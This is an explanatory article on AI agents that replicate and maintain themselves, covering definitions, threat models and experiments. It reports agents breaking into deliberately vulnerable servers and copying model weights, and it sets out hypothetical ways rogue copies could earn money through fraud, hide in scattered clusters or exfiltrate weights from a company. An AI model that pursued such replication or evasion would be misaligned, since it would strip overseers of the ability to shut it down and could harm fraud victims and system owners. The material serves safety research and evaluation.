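# AI Models That Run and Maintain Themselves: The Catastrophic Risk and How It Is Measured

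## What it means for an AI model to run and maintain itself

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, make working copies of itself and cope with new obstacles, all without human help. AI developers began to list it as a catastrophic risk in 2023. People ordinarily stop an AI system by closing its account or switching off the machine it runs on, but a system capable of ARA might keep running anyway. ARA requires many skills, from renting a server to repairing a crashed program, and the AI systems of 2026 have only some of them.

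### What a running model depends on

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. At two bytes per weight, the file for a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte. Running a model to produce output, which engineers call inference, requires enough fast memory to hold the weights. For capable models, that usually means the specialised processors (GPUs) used in data centres. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a model with 27 billion weights on a single Nvidia A100 GPU and one with 122 billion on two newer H100s. Both were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights.

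Running a model produces text, so the model needs software called a harness to take actions such as opening accounts or fixing servers. The harness passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back, and stores instructions and memory between steps. A model that runs in a loop inside a harness is an agent. Most agents do not hold the weights of the model that drives them. The harness runs on a rented server or somebody's laptop and sends requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own computers and bills an account. Either that company or the owner of the machine running the harness can shut the agent down.

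Somebody also has to pay both of them. The data centre draws electricity from a grid, and people run the power plants, as the research group AI Impacts points out. Other people do maintenance that gets little attention as long as it is done. They replace failed processors, restart crashed programs, renew expired passwords and rewrite the harness when a website changes its layout.

Self-operation means running without a person to start, direct, pay for or approve the work. Self-maintenance means keeping the necessary software, accounts, funds and hardware in working order without human help. A system can do the first without the second. For example, a nightly backup script runs unattended, but it fails every night once its password expires. Ordinary software can restart itself after a crash, so the important part of self-maintenance is fixing faults that nobody planned for, such as two software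 packages that no longer work together or a payment service that has changed its rules.

Evaluators can judge how independent a system is by checking which of the things it depends on (weights, computer, harness, accounts, money, electricity, repair) it could supply or replace if the people who now supply them stopped.

### Degrees of independence

Going through the list gives a rough ladder:

1. An agent works unattended on its owner's account.
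2. An agent pays its own bills.
3. A model runs from its own copy of the weights.
4. A model makes further copies of itself.
5. A population of AI systems could also keep up its own hardware.

*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, gives an example of an agent working unattended. A woman named Alice has an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular early in 2026. She tells it to put a copy of itself on a rented server and goes to bed. Overnight, the agent uses her hosting account to create the server, installs OpenClaw there, transfers its instruction files and starts the copy. Both agents still get everything they need through Alice, and she can shut them both down, so an agent's ability to copy itself is little evidence that it is independent.

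Paying the bills removes one of the things Alice supplied. Conway Research's *Automaton* (2026) is an open-source agent built around this idea. On its first start it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, and from then on it buys server time and model access out of its own balance. As the balance falls it switches to cheaper models and drops inessential tasks, and at zero it stops. It buys from an online marketplace that requires no account and no identity check, according to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless. Whether such an agent lasts is a matter of arithmetic, which Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write as

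E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and the right-hand side is what it spends over the same period, including the money it wastes on failed attempts.

The Automaton depends partly on people, although Conway Research advertises it as an AI that needs no human. A person writes its first instruction and can add money to its wallet. It buys access to models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers could refuse to serve it. Its published design is also not evidence that any automaton has covered its costs.

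A model that has its own copy of the weights can run without a model company's permission. The copies in Palisade's experiments ran this way, with the full weights and inference on the machine each copy occupied. Air and colleagues write that such a copy has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. This is true of the software, but the researchers had set up the machines for the experiments, and the copies earned no money to pay for them.

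In the same experiments, copies made further copies. The researchers gave one instruction to an agent driven by the 27-billion-weight model on a server in Canada. The agent broke into a deliberately insecure test server in the United States and installed its weights, harness and instruction there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human intervention, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. They also tested agents driven by Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, so those agents installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It seems wrong to call that self-replication, because the installed model is a successor that may be less capable than the original or behave differently.

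The highest level is a self-sufficient AI population, which does not exist yet. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, defines it by supposing that every human suddenly dies. The population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could still go on making more copies of itself indefinitely. The AI systems' ability alone would not be enough, because the robots and factories would already have to be in place. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026) also discusses weaker versions of the milestone, such as a population of AI systems that still needs some people to do unskilled physical work under its direction.

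A real system can skip steps. Palisade's copies had their own weights and made further copies, but had no income. An automaton has a wallet but doesn't hold its own weights. Qu and colleagues use four different levels: an agent that depends on a sponsor, one that funds itself, one that survives by replicating, and one that also rewrites its own tools and strategies as conditions change. They let the agent buy inference from other companies at every level and leave hardware out, so an agent at the top level could still depend a good deal on people. Even so, they wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed.

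### Where the term comes from

The idea entered AI testing with GPT-4. Before releasing it in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to see whether the model could replicate and gather resources on its own. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server, a small amount of money and an account for calling a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to disrupt. ARC found it ineffective at this. Any copies would have been of the program only, and all of them would have called a model that somebody else was running.

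Later in 2023, ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals (now METR), published its first public report on such tests. That report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a cluster of three abilities: acquiring resources, copying oneself, and adapting to new challenges.

Those three phrases do not set a threshold, so Hjalmar Wijk, a colleague on the team, tried to define one. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* (2023) imagines a system set up in an unmonitored data centre with a computer, internet access, some money, and a copy of its own weights and harness. The system meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas that start out about as well equipped as it did, and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". To do so, it has to earn more than its upkeep costs, spend the surplus on computing power,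 install itself on new machines and deal with whatever goes wrong. Wijk offered this as a personal attempt, not the team's official definition, but it is more exact than most later definitions.

The test gives the system its weights at the start, so it doesn't measure whether the system can escape from its developer. An open-weight model wouldn't need to, because its weights are already public. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast includes stealing the weights as one of four parts of the ability, along with obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. Anyone comparing results on "autonomous replication" therefore has to check which definition each test used.

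Wijk also deliberately set a low threshold. A system only has to go from one copy to a few, on the assumption that a system which can do that can do it many times over. It must survive the changes one might expect in about a year, but it need not cope with a world in which every bank requires customers to appear in person. Building a custom data centre counts as evidence that a system is well past the threshold. ARA in this sense requires far less than self-sufficiency. A system could have it while depending on power companies, chip factories and cloud providers, as a human freelancer does.

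### Worms, better models and copied personas

OpenAI traces the phrase "autonomously replicate" to the Morris worm, a self-copying program by Robert Morris that spread between computers in 1988. A worm is fixed code whose author decides in advance how it will spread. Once administrators close those routes, it can't spread further until a person writes a new version. An AI agent, by contrast, can examine an unfamiliar machine and work out what to do there. In Palisade's chain, every server had a different weakness, and the single initial instruction included nothing about the later servers.

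The worm lacks an agent's adaptability, but at present it is much smaller and more reliable. It runs on ordinary computers, whereas even the smaller models in Palisade's tests needed a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. It also does the same thing each time, while most of the Palisade agents failed more often than they succeeded.

Self-improvement, in the sense that matters for AI risk, means building a more capable model. A system could copy and maintain itself for years without doing this, and a model could help design its successor while human engineers maintained all the machines. Cotra expects a self-sufficient population of models to quickly train better ones, but leaves this out of the definition because copying and upkeep do not require it.

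This distinction is less clear in practice, because adaptation can involve some training. Wijk counts fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, among the skills that a system near the threshold might use to get past an obstacle. Marketing also blurs the distinction. Conway Research calls its agent "self-improving" because it can edit its own source code and install new tools, but those edits change the harness and leave the underlying model as its developer made it.

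Alice's agent copied even less data that night. An OpenClaw agent consists of a few text files that describe its personality, instructions and memories. They total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a twenty-millionth the size of a terabyte of weights. A program can send them in under a second, and any server that can run the free OpenClaw software can host the agent. Eggsyntax calls agents that spread this way personality self-replicators, and thinks they are likely to appear sooner than models that copy their weights and to do less harm.

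An agent that copies only its persona has little to move, but each copy still depends on somebody else's model, so copying it is more like opening a second account than making a second model. If the company that runs the model recognises these agents and refuses to serve them, every copy that relies on it stops at once. The agent can try another provider. If it moves to an open-weight model on a machine that it pays for itself, the persona has its own weights, though not the ones it began with, and the distinction between copying a persona and copying a model starts to blur.

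### Two hard cases

Suppose a criminal sets up an agent to run online scams, gives it a wallet with some money, and then goes to prison. Does the agent now run itself?

If a person starts an agent, chooses its goal and then leaves, it makes more sense to apply the test from the moment the person leaves than to exclude the agent because a person started it. People start every AI system, so that exclusion would leave nothing in the category. If the agent is only spending down the money in its wallet, it will stop when the money runs out and doesn't satisfy the definition. If it earns more than it spends, renews what expires and finds a new server when it loses the old one, it satisfies the definition, whoever wrote its first instruction. Any further copying is then rogue replication, which means ARA by agents that no person or organisation controls.

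*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild. The work is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but it starts from a real project. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents. An agent like this can become ownerless if its owner dies or loses the cryptographic keys, or if it belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. Hu and Fangting write that the agent then "can only go bankrupt", because anyone who adds money to its wallet, even decades later, sets it going again.

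An agent that waits for a stranger's donation doesn't meet the definition of maintaining itself, because it relies on human help. Hu and Fangting describe the infrastructure as impossible to shut down, yet they list companies that could cut such an agent off, including the issuers of some of the digital currencies it would use. Qu and colleagues say that most existing agents of this type have a single source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency, which makes them fragile.

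An agent could run for a year without help, paying its bills and fixing its own faults, and then stop for good because one hosting company closed its account.

The agent ran itself for that year and fixed whatever broke, but it still falls short of ARA. Wijk expects a system to survive ordinary changes, such as Amazon's cloud service blocking the type of browsing agent it started with, and a closed account is a change of about that size. Qu and colleagues would place the agent at their self-funding level, where having money doesn't protect an agent because everything runs through one host. The year is weak evidence of independence, since it may show only that nobody at the company had looked. It would have been better evidence if the agent had lost the account in its first week and set itself up elsewhere.

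A system can therefore rely on companies and still count as running and maintaining itself, as long as it doesn't depend on any particular one. The one-account agent could still have done harm, because it had a year to act and nobody could close the account until someone noticed the agent.

### Capability and propensity

Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability, whether a system succeeds if it tries, and propensity, whether it tries. Their experiments measured capability by telling agents to replicate and counting how often they succeeded.

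Separating capability from propensity makes a large difference to the results for their largest model. The model refused the instruction in 77 of 124 attempts and produced a working copy in 9 of the other 47, which gives the reported success rate of 19%. Counting the refusals as failures would lower the rate to 7%. The higher figure is the better measure of capability, because a refusal isn't evidence of whether the model could have succeeded, and people who hold a model's weights can often train it not to refuse. Refusals also measure only part of propensity, since a model that refuses to copy itself on request might still try to do so unasked in another situation, and one that complies with every request might never try on its own.

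A propensity can also come from outside the model. The imprisoned criminal's agent did not need its own drive to survive, because its owner had instructed it to survive, and the builders of the Automaton openly did the same. A model's propensities hardly matter until it has the capability to run and maintain itself. After that, what happens depends on its own propensities and on those of everyone who can give it instructions.

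## Why independent operation is counted as a catastrophic risk

An AI system that pays its own server bills is not a catastrophe in itself. Plenty of software runs for years without anyone looking at it. AI developers treat ARA as a catastrophic risk because it could lead to one through a chain of events:

1. A model comes to run outside anyone's control.
2. It obtains enough money or computing power to keep going.
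3. It makes copies of itself until there are a great many.
4. People can't shut the copies down.
5. The copies do harm on a very large scale, for example by helping to release a biological weapon.

The conclusion needs all five steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 70% chance given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. At 90% per step, it would be 59%. This is one reason people who agree about most of the details can disagree so much about how worried to be. The steps also tend to be correlated, since a model that is skilled enough to earn its running costs online is more likely to be skilled enough to hide.

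A model could get out of control in several ways. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a model running without its developer's safety measures. It considers several possible causes, including the AI itself, company insiders and outside hackers, alone or together. Open release is a simpler route, because anyone can then tell the model to copy itself. Air and colleagues distinguish such deliberate launches from replication that an agent starts on its own initiative, which they say faces additional barriers. An obvious one is that a company's model would have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre.

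One malicious or curious person with a capable open-weight model would be enough to create this risk, even if the model never tried to escape on its own. Such people exist. In 2023, someone gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, though it was far too weak to make any progress.

### METR's search for a barrier

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written for METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) looked for a step where this chain would fail and found no decisive barrier.

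The chain of events that Clymer and colleagues describe starts with a model leaving its developer's control by one of the routes above. The agents then need an income. One possible source is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's executives or suppliers to get payments redirected. If rogue agents took 5% of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That would support many agents, but the 5% share is an assumption, and they would be competing for victims with human criminals who also use AI.

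Next, the agents would have to turn the money into computing power without a legal identity. Clymer and colleagues thought shell companies would probably get them past basic identity checks. Agents could also buy gaming GPUs from shops. The researchers estimated that these GPUs made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference. They envisioned a population of agents that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

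Very large models would be awkward to run on scattered hardware, because no single machine could hold one. Wijk had worked through an example a few months earlier, in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It assumes a model with 10 trillion weights at one byte each, split across 20 servers of eight H100 GPUs. The model uses a quarter of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) and does two operations per weight, so each server has to perform

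2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token.

The servers must also pass about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to one another for every token. A connection of one gigabyte per second can therefore handle at most about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to 15,000 to be realistic, a rate that would use 20–25% of the servers' capacity. He concluded that this "probably works but not obviously", and that a worse connection or a different model design could make it much harder.

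Clymer and colleagues suggested that agents could evade the authorities by spreading themselves over many small, hidden clusters of computers. After talking to specialists, they concluded that agents which competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of the clusters. This conclusion depends heavily on the agents' competence. In the exchange with Greenblatt, Wijk had imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each working out its own security, and pointed out that governments have found insurgencies and hacker networks very hard to eliminate. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the error that exposed one cell might expose many others.

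Independent operation could be unlikely even if no single barrier is decisive. Several obstacles that each stop most attempts would together stop nearly all of them.

Even a large population of copies that nobody could shut down would not be a catastrophe until it did something terrible. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* suggests that copies could work on improving a particular dangerous skill, such as designing biological weapons. They could also do serious damage by committing huge numbers of ordinary crimes, such as ransomware attacks, blackmail or paying people to break the law. Wijk, however, wrote in 2024 that the skills needed to survive would probably not be enough to do significant damage. For that, the agents would need considerably more ability, many more resources, or an existing role in somewhere like the military. The last step in the chain, causing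 catastrophic harm, therefore requires more than ARA, and it is the step that the literature has worked out least.

### What tests before release can no longer rule out

A second argument for worrying about ARA doesn't require saying how the harm would come about. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous capabilities. Each test gives the model a particular harness, a budget and a limited time. If the model fails by a wide enough margin, the developer can reasonably conclude that it will not become dangerous when users build a somewhat better harness.

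*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* argues that once a model is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), it becomes much harder to conclude from a failed test that the model lacks an ability. Copies outside human control might run for years, and there might be thousands or millions of them. They could buy faster computers, write themselves better harnesses, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors. If a model fails a biology test after a day's work with $100 of computing power, that is poor evidence about what 10,000 copies with an income could do in two years, because by then they might have a different harness and different weights.

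The 2023 definition of ARA leaves out escape for the same reason. It is meant to help developers limit the risk even if the weights are stolen or leaked and someone fine-tunes the model to bring out more of its abilities.

I would be a mistake to read this as an argument that the risk is high.

The risk from a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is hard to bound, though that alone does not show that it is catastrophic. The risk from open-weight models that are not capable of ARA is also hard to bound, because people who download one can improve its harness, fine-tune it and run it for as long as they like. With an ARA-capable model, all this could happen without any person wanting it or paying for it.

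The argument is probably more useful in reverse, since ruling out ARA is, as Greenblatt pointed out, a fairly natural way to rule out most of the direct danger from a model. A model that can't rent a server and keep a program running on it is unlikely to take over anything by itself. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described the tests' original purpose in similar terms. He wrote that ARA began mainly as a benchmark that was easier to measure than the threats it roughly correlates with. According to Ngo, Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, told him that Christiano regretted how far people had come to treat ARA as a threat in its own right.

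### The 2024 debate

Ngo, Greenblatt and Wijk were all commenting on a post on the forum LessWrong, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Segerie, who works at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argued that AI safety researchers and governments were neglecting the danger, and called for a non-proliferation treaty. Segerie thought that a model which could both replicate and fully adapt would be past a point of no return, because its weights would already be on file-sharing networks and copies could lie dormant on personal computers. In Segerie's view, shutting down the internet to stop them would starve cities, since the world's logistics depend on it.

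After that, Segerie expected natural selection to favor the copies that were best at avoiding shutdown, so the population would become harder to remove and more inclined to preserve itself. Segerie estimated a 60% chance that full ARA would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control, but didn't expect the first such systems to kill everyone.

Ngo thought nearly the opposite. Replication is a low bar, he argued, because it involves tasks like buying computing power, which most people could do. The more plausible routes to catastrophe involve hacking at an expert or superhuman level, so there should be a large gap between the first model that can replicate and the first that can do enormous harm. Greenblatt replied that replicating would probably take a decent software engineer, though not an amazing one. Ngo accepted this and stood by the general point, rightly I think it fair to say,

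 since a decent software engineer is still a long way from a superhuman hacker.

Ngo's other objection was that a rogue population would struggle to compete. It would operate on the fringes of society and have to keep fending off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If it grew big enough to spend large sums, it would have to fool the police too. Ngo agreed that a superintelligent system could do all this. For models of roughly human ability, he worried much more about the millions of copies people would deploy on purpose, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. He compared worrying about rogue replication to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive.

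Several commenters thought this underestimated what a population of rogue agents could get without paying. One pointed out that agents good at hacking could steal computing power, and another that they could steal the AI companies' progress instead of matching it. They might not even have to steal it, because they could upgrade by downloading each new open-weight model. Banks and the police can use the same models, however, as well as the better ones whose weights companies don't release.

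Another commenter argued that rogue agents would face even tougher competition. Before any model can replicate independently, companies will be running similar agents under human supervision and reinvesting the profits in more of them. That should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power it uses, so a rogue agent doing honest work would earn barely enough to keep running, let alone to pay for copies. This is a good argument against a population of rogue agents supporting itself through freelance work, but it is weaker if the agents rely on fraud or stolen computers.

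Greenblatt largely agreed with Ngo, but made an important exception for the case where governments slow AI development down because it has become too dangerous. Rogue agents would not stop, and they would be harder to track than companies, which have human employees. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle rogue agents. Greenblatt thought throttling them might be considerably harder, and guessed that powerful AI systems at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Épiphanie Gédéon, who was working on the subject with Segerie, similarly argued that governments might still be able to pause work on superintelligence at a late stage, but that nobody can do much about a self-sustaining agent once somebody has released it.

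Wijk defended a narrower claim, that rogue AI systems of about human level might be hard to shut down completely in a world like today's. He expected the world to be able to deny them most of the GPU supply, and said he was not arguing for a main focus on fairly unintelligent agents causing disaster by replicating. Segerie conceded to Ngo that parts of the post were overstated and that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. By the end, the two sides were closer than they had first appeared. Few of them expected the first rogue populations to take over the world, and they still disagreed mostly about how much such a population would interfere later on.

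### Why METR gave the threat a low priority

METR's analysis, published that November, reached a similar position. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes thought large-scale rogue replication was plausible but were unsure whether it would ever be an important threat, because many conditions would have to hold at once. A developer would have to release a sufficiently capable model or fail to protect it. The agents would have to compete successfully with people using comparable models. They would also have to add substantially to the harm those people could already do. METR therefore gave low priority to a separate capability threshold for rogue replication.

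A separate threshold for independent operation is worth having if it would lead a developer to do something that its other thresholds would not. If Ngo is right about the gap in skill, a model that could cause catastrophic harm after escaping would already have crossed thresholds for hacking or AI research. The main safeguard would also be the same, since protecting the weights from theft makes it harder for a model to copy them elsewhere. This reasoning is weaker for open-weight models. A developer can't protect the weights after publishing them, so it would need to know before release whether the model can operate independently.

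Models inside AI companies also have more resources than escaped models do. When Wijk suggested that a model unable to evade shutdown could not pose much of a threat, Greenblatt objected that a company might give the same model extensive access to the company's systems, with few controls. Wijk agreed that his claim covered only rogue agents operating independently. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reflects this concern. It assesses the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

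### What later writing has added

The 2024 debate mostly treated a model acting inside a company and a model that has escaped as competing worries. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical case in which one model does both. A model working inside a leading AI company starts acting to preserve itself after a routine update to its training. Over several weeks it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, then copies its weights to outside servers and pays for more. Because such a model could use the company's resources to prepare, it would not have to start from outside with little money. The scenario assumes, however, that nobody at the company notices for weeks.

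*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the natural selection argument that copies which are better at making money and avoiding detection will replace the rest, until people can no longer regain control. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* (2026), by a LessWrong user called Derelict, gives a more specific mechanism. An agent could try to improve its harness each time it copied itself. The copies would then vary, and the versions that spread best would become more common, without any change to the weights.

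The objection that evolution is slow applies less to agents, because they could choose their changes for a reason and test them in the real world, whereas biological mutations are random. How far the process could go depends on how much a better harness can improve a fixed model, and nobody has measured that for a population of self-copying agents. One commenter proposed measuring it by evolving harnesses inside a game, which seems sensible.

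Derelict discusses an experiment in which agents spread through a test network by running open-weight models on the machines they took over. Such agents don't need an income, so they skip the step in the chain of earning money and renting computers. Derelict contrasts them with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in 2026. About 700 agents took part directly, and according to Derelict, each apparently had a fixed budget and stopped working when the budget ran out.

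Another LessWrong user replied that stolen computers would be of limited use to rogue agents. The user argued that the hardware that runs the best models is so valuable that its owners watch it closely, and that defenders will have better models than the intruders. The user forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's computing power for inference, but allowed for exceptions, such as AI companies neglecting their own security or regulation preventing them from using their best models for defence.

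A commenter who works in computer security was less reassured, and estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. Both views could be right, because poorly defended office computers may be easy to compromise, but most of them can run only small models. This suggests a persistent and expensive criminal nuisance more than a takeover, at least until small models become much more capable.

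The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a larger outbreak, with about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026 and a million by April 2027. Most originate with a person who deploys them carelessly or releases them on purpose. In November 2026, 70% are just making money, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare, and 3% have destructive goals. These figures are guesses, but the scenario illustrates how rogue copies could have different aims and how governments might launch some of them.

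If an AI model operated independently, it would be hard to know whom to hold responsible for its actions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises included a simulated meeting of senior US national security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. The available responses are also crude. A 2025 RAND paper by Michael Vermeer examined three that the United States might in theory use alone, at short notice and worldwide: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools sent to counter the rogue system.

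## Copying a model onto a new machine

An agent that copies itself has to get through five stages:

1. Gain access to another machine.
2. Move the weights and the harness onto it.
3. Start inference there, which usually means installing other software first.
4. Check that the copy works.
5. Give the copy the same task, so that it can make further copies.

Sending a file is simple in principle, though a large model can take a long time to transfer. The new machine may also lack enough disk space, a suitable GPU or a program that the model needs, and the agent has to notice and deal with the problem.

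The stage where agents fail most often depends on how much help they get. In 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, agents with general-purpose harnesses usually broke into a deliberately weak target but then failed to move the weights or start inference. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave their agents special software for copying the model, and breaking in was the hardest stage for those agents.

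### Copying when the agent already has access

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest of these experiments. The researchers tested two open-weight models at Fudan University in Shanghai, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They put each model in a harness on a server with eight A100 GPUs and told it to replicate itself as a running copy on the same server, so it did not have to break into another machine. A run counted as a success if the copy could do everything the original could and keep running separately from it. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten runs and the Llama agent in five of ten, and neither ever refused.

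Some of the failures came from basic mistakes. In three runs, the Llama agent never had a workable plan. For instance, it overlooked that a copy needs a running model and started a dummy server instead. In another failed run, an agent suspected that two programs were trying to use the same network port and shut down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt.

The next year, the same group tested agents driven by 32 different models on a harder version of the task, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each agent had to copy itself from one container to another on the same physical server. A container is a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. To obtain the second container, the agent had to log in to a service with credentials the researchers supplied. The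 researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of software to install, so the agent had to find out what was missing. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten runs. The agents driven by Qwen2.5-32B and by a 123-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral did best, with seven successes each. An agent driven by a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. These rates are rough, because seven successes in ten runs could come from a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

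Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a general test of abilities such as coding and reasoning, replicated successfully more often (the correlation was 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. This suggests that a model can gain the ability to replicate by getting better at ordinary computer work, without anyone training it to replicate.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether one agent, driven by Qwen2.5-72B, could copy itself onto machines that lacked basic software, had other programs using the network ports it needed, or had too little disk space. The agent installed the missing tools, stopped the programs that were in the way, and deleted files from the target machine to make room.

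OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues think the models could have done more with better harnesses, and complain that the companies published too few details for others to check. But the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks also differed. OpenAI's tasks included a Bitcoin wallet where the Fudan test had a simple login, and both companies asked their models to install a small open-weight model, while the Fudan agents copied themselves.

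The 2024 paper also drew criticism from several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, who thought it made too much of an easy task. Greg_Colbourn (2024) had shared it there in a post also called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Joseph Miller wrote that replication, as the paper defined it, was "just another programming task that is not especially difficult". The agent could only duplicate itself within a machine it had already been given. To spread like a virus, it would need to earn money or break into other servers, and Miller thought the language models of the time could do neither. Will Howard pointed out that the agent had ready-made scripts to run, and that ordinary computer viruses have long copied themselves.

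David Manheim agreed that the paper shouldn't change the mind of anyone who was paying attention, but thought OpenAI's o1 pro was "shockingly close" to being able to both hack and get money.

Miller's criticism seems right about the first study but a little harsh about the second. In the second, 21 of the 32 agents failed all ten runs, so the task was hard for many models of the time, even if a competent system administrator would find it easy. But in both studies the researchers gave the agents access that a model spreading by itself would first have to get.

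### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade also tested whether agents could break into the machine they were copying a model onto. RepliBench, the British set of tests, scores the parts of replication separately, but Palisade's agents had to complete the whole process in sequence. In most of the more than 1,000 runs, an agent in one container had to break into a second container, install a working model and harness there, and get a reply from the new model.

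The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four cover the break-in, from finding the target application to taking full control of the machine. The other four are finding the model files, copying them across, starting inference and getting an answer from the copy. A run that reached the eighth milestone counted as a success, whether or not the copy could make another.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single planted flaw that was easy to exploit, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. Breaking into the application was enough to reach the machine behind it, whereas a real attacker would typically need further steps. The researchers also told the agents to replicate and which server to attack, so the runs measure the agents' ability to replicate rather than their tendency to do so without being told. Other researchers have studied that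 tendency by putting agents under operational pressure.

The results against the first target were as follows. The last column leaves out the runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
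| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals raises the success rate most for models that refused often. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. Opus 4.6's rate falls less, from 81% to 72%.

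The Claude and GPT models were installing Qwen3.5-122B, not copying themselves, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into a vulnerable server and set up another company's model there.

The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the two are equally capable, because with so few runs, the true rate for each could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The Qwen model also had less data to move, since it copied its own 27 billion weights while GPT-5.4 had to copy a file of about 119 gigabytes, and the two used different harnesses. The tie does show that a model anyone can download, running on a single data-centre GPU, performed in the same range as a leading commercial model released in March 2026.

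### Where the attempts failed

Across the ten models, 428 runs had no refusal. The agents took full control of the target in 356 of these, moved the weights in 186, started inference in 106 and got an answer from the copy in 78. The most common failure, in 170 runs, was taking control but not getting the weights in place. Another 80 runs got the weights in place but failed to start inference, and 72 failed to break in. These totals depend on the mix of models, but they show that hacking was a small part of the difficulty when the targets were this weak.

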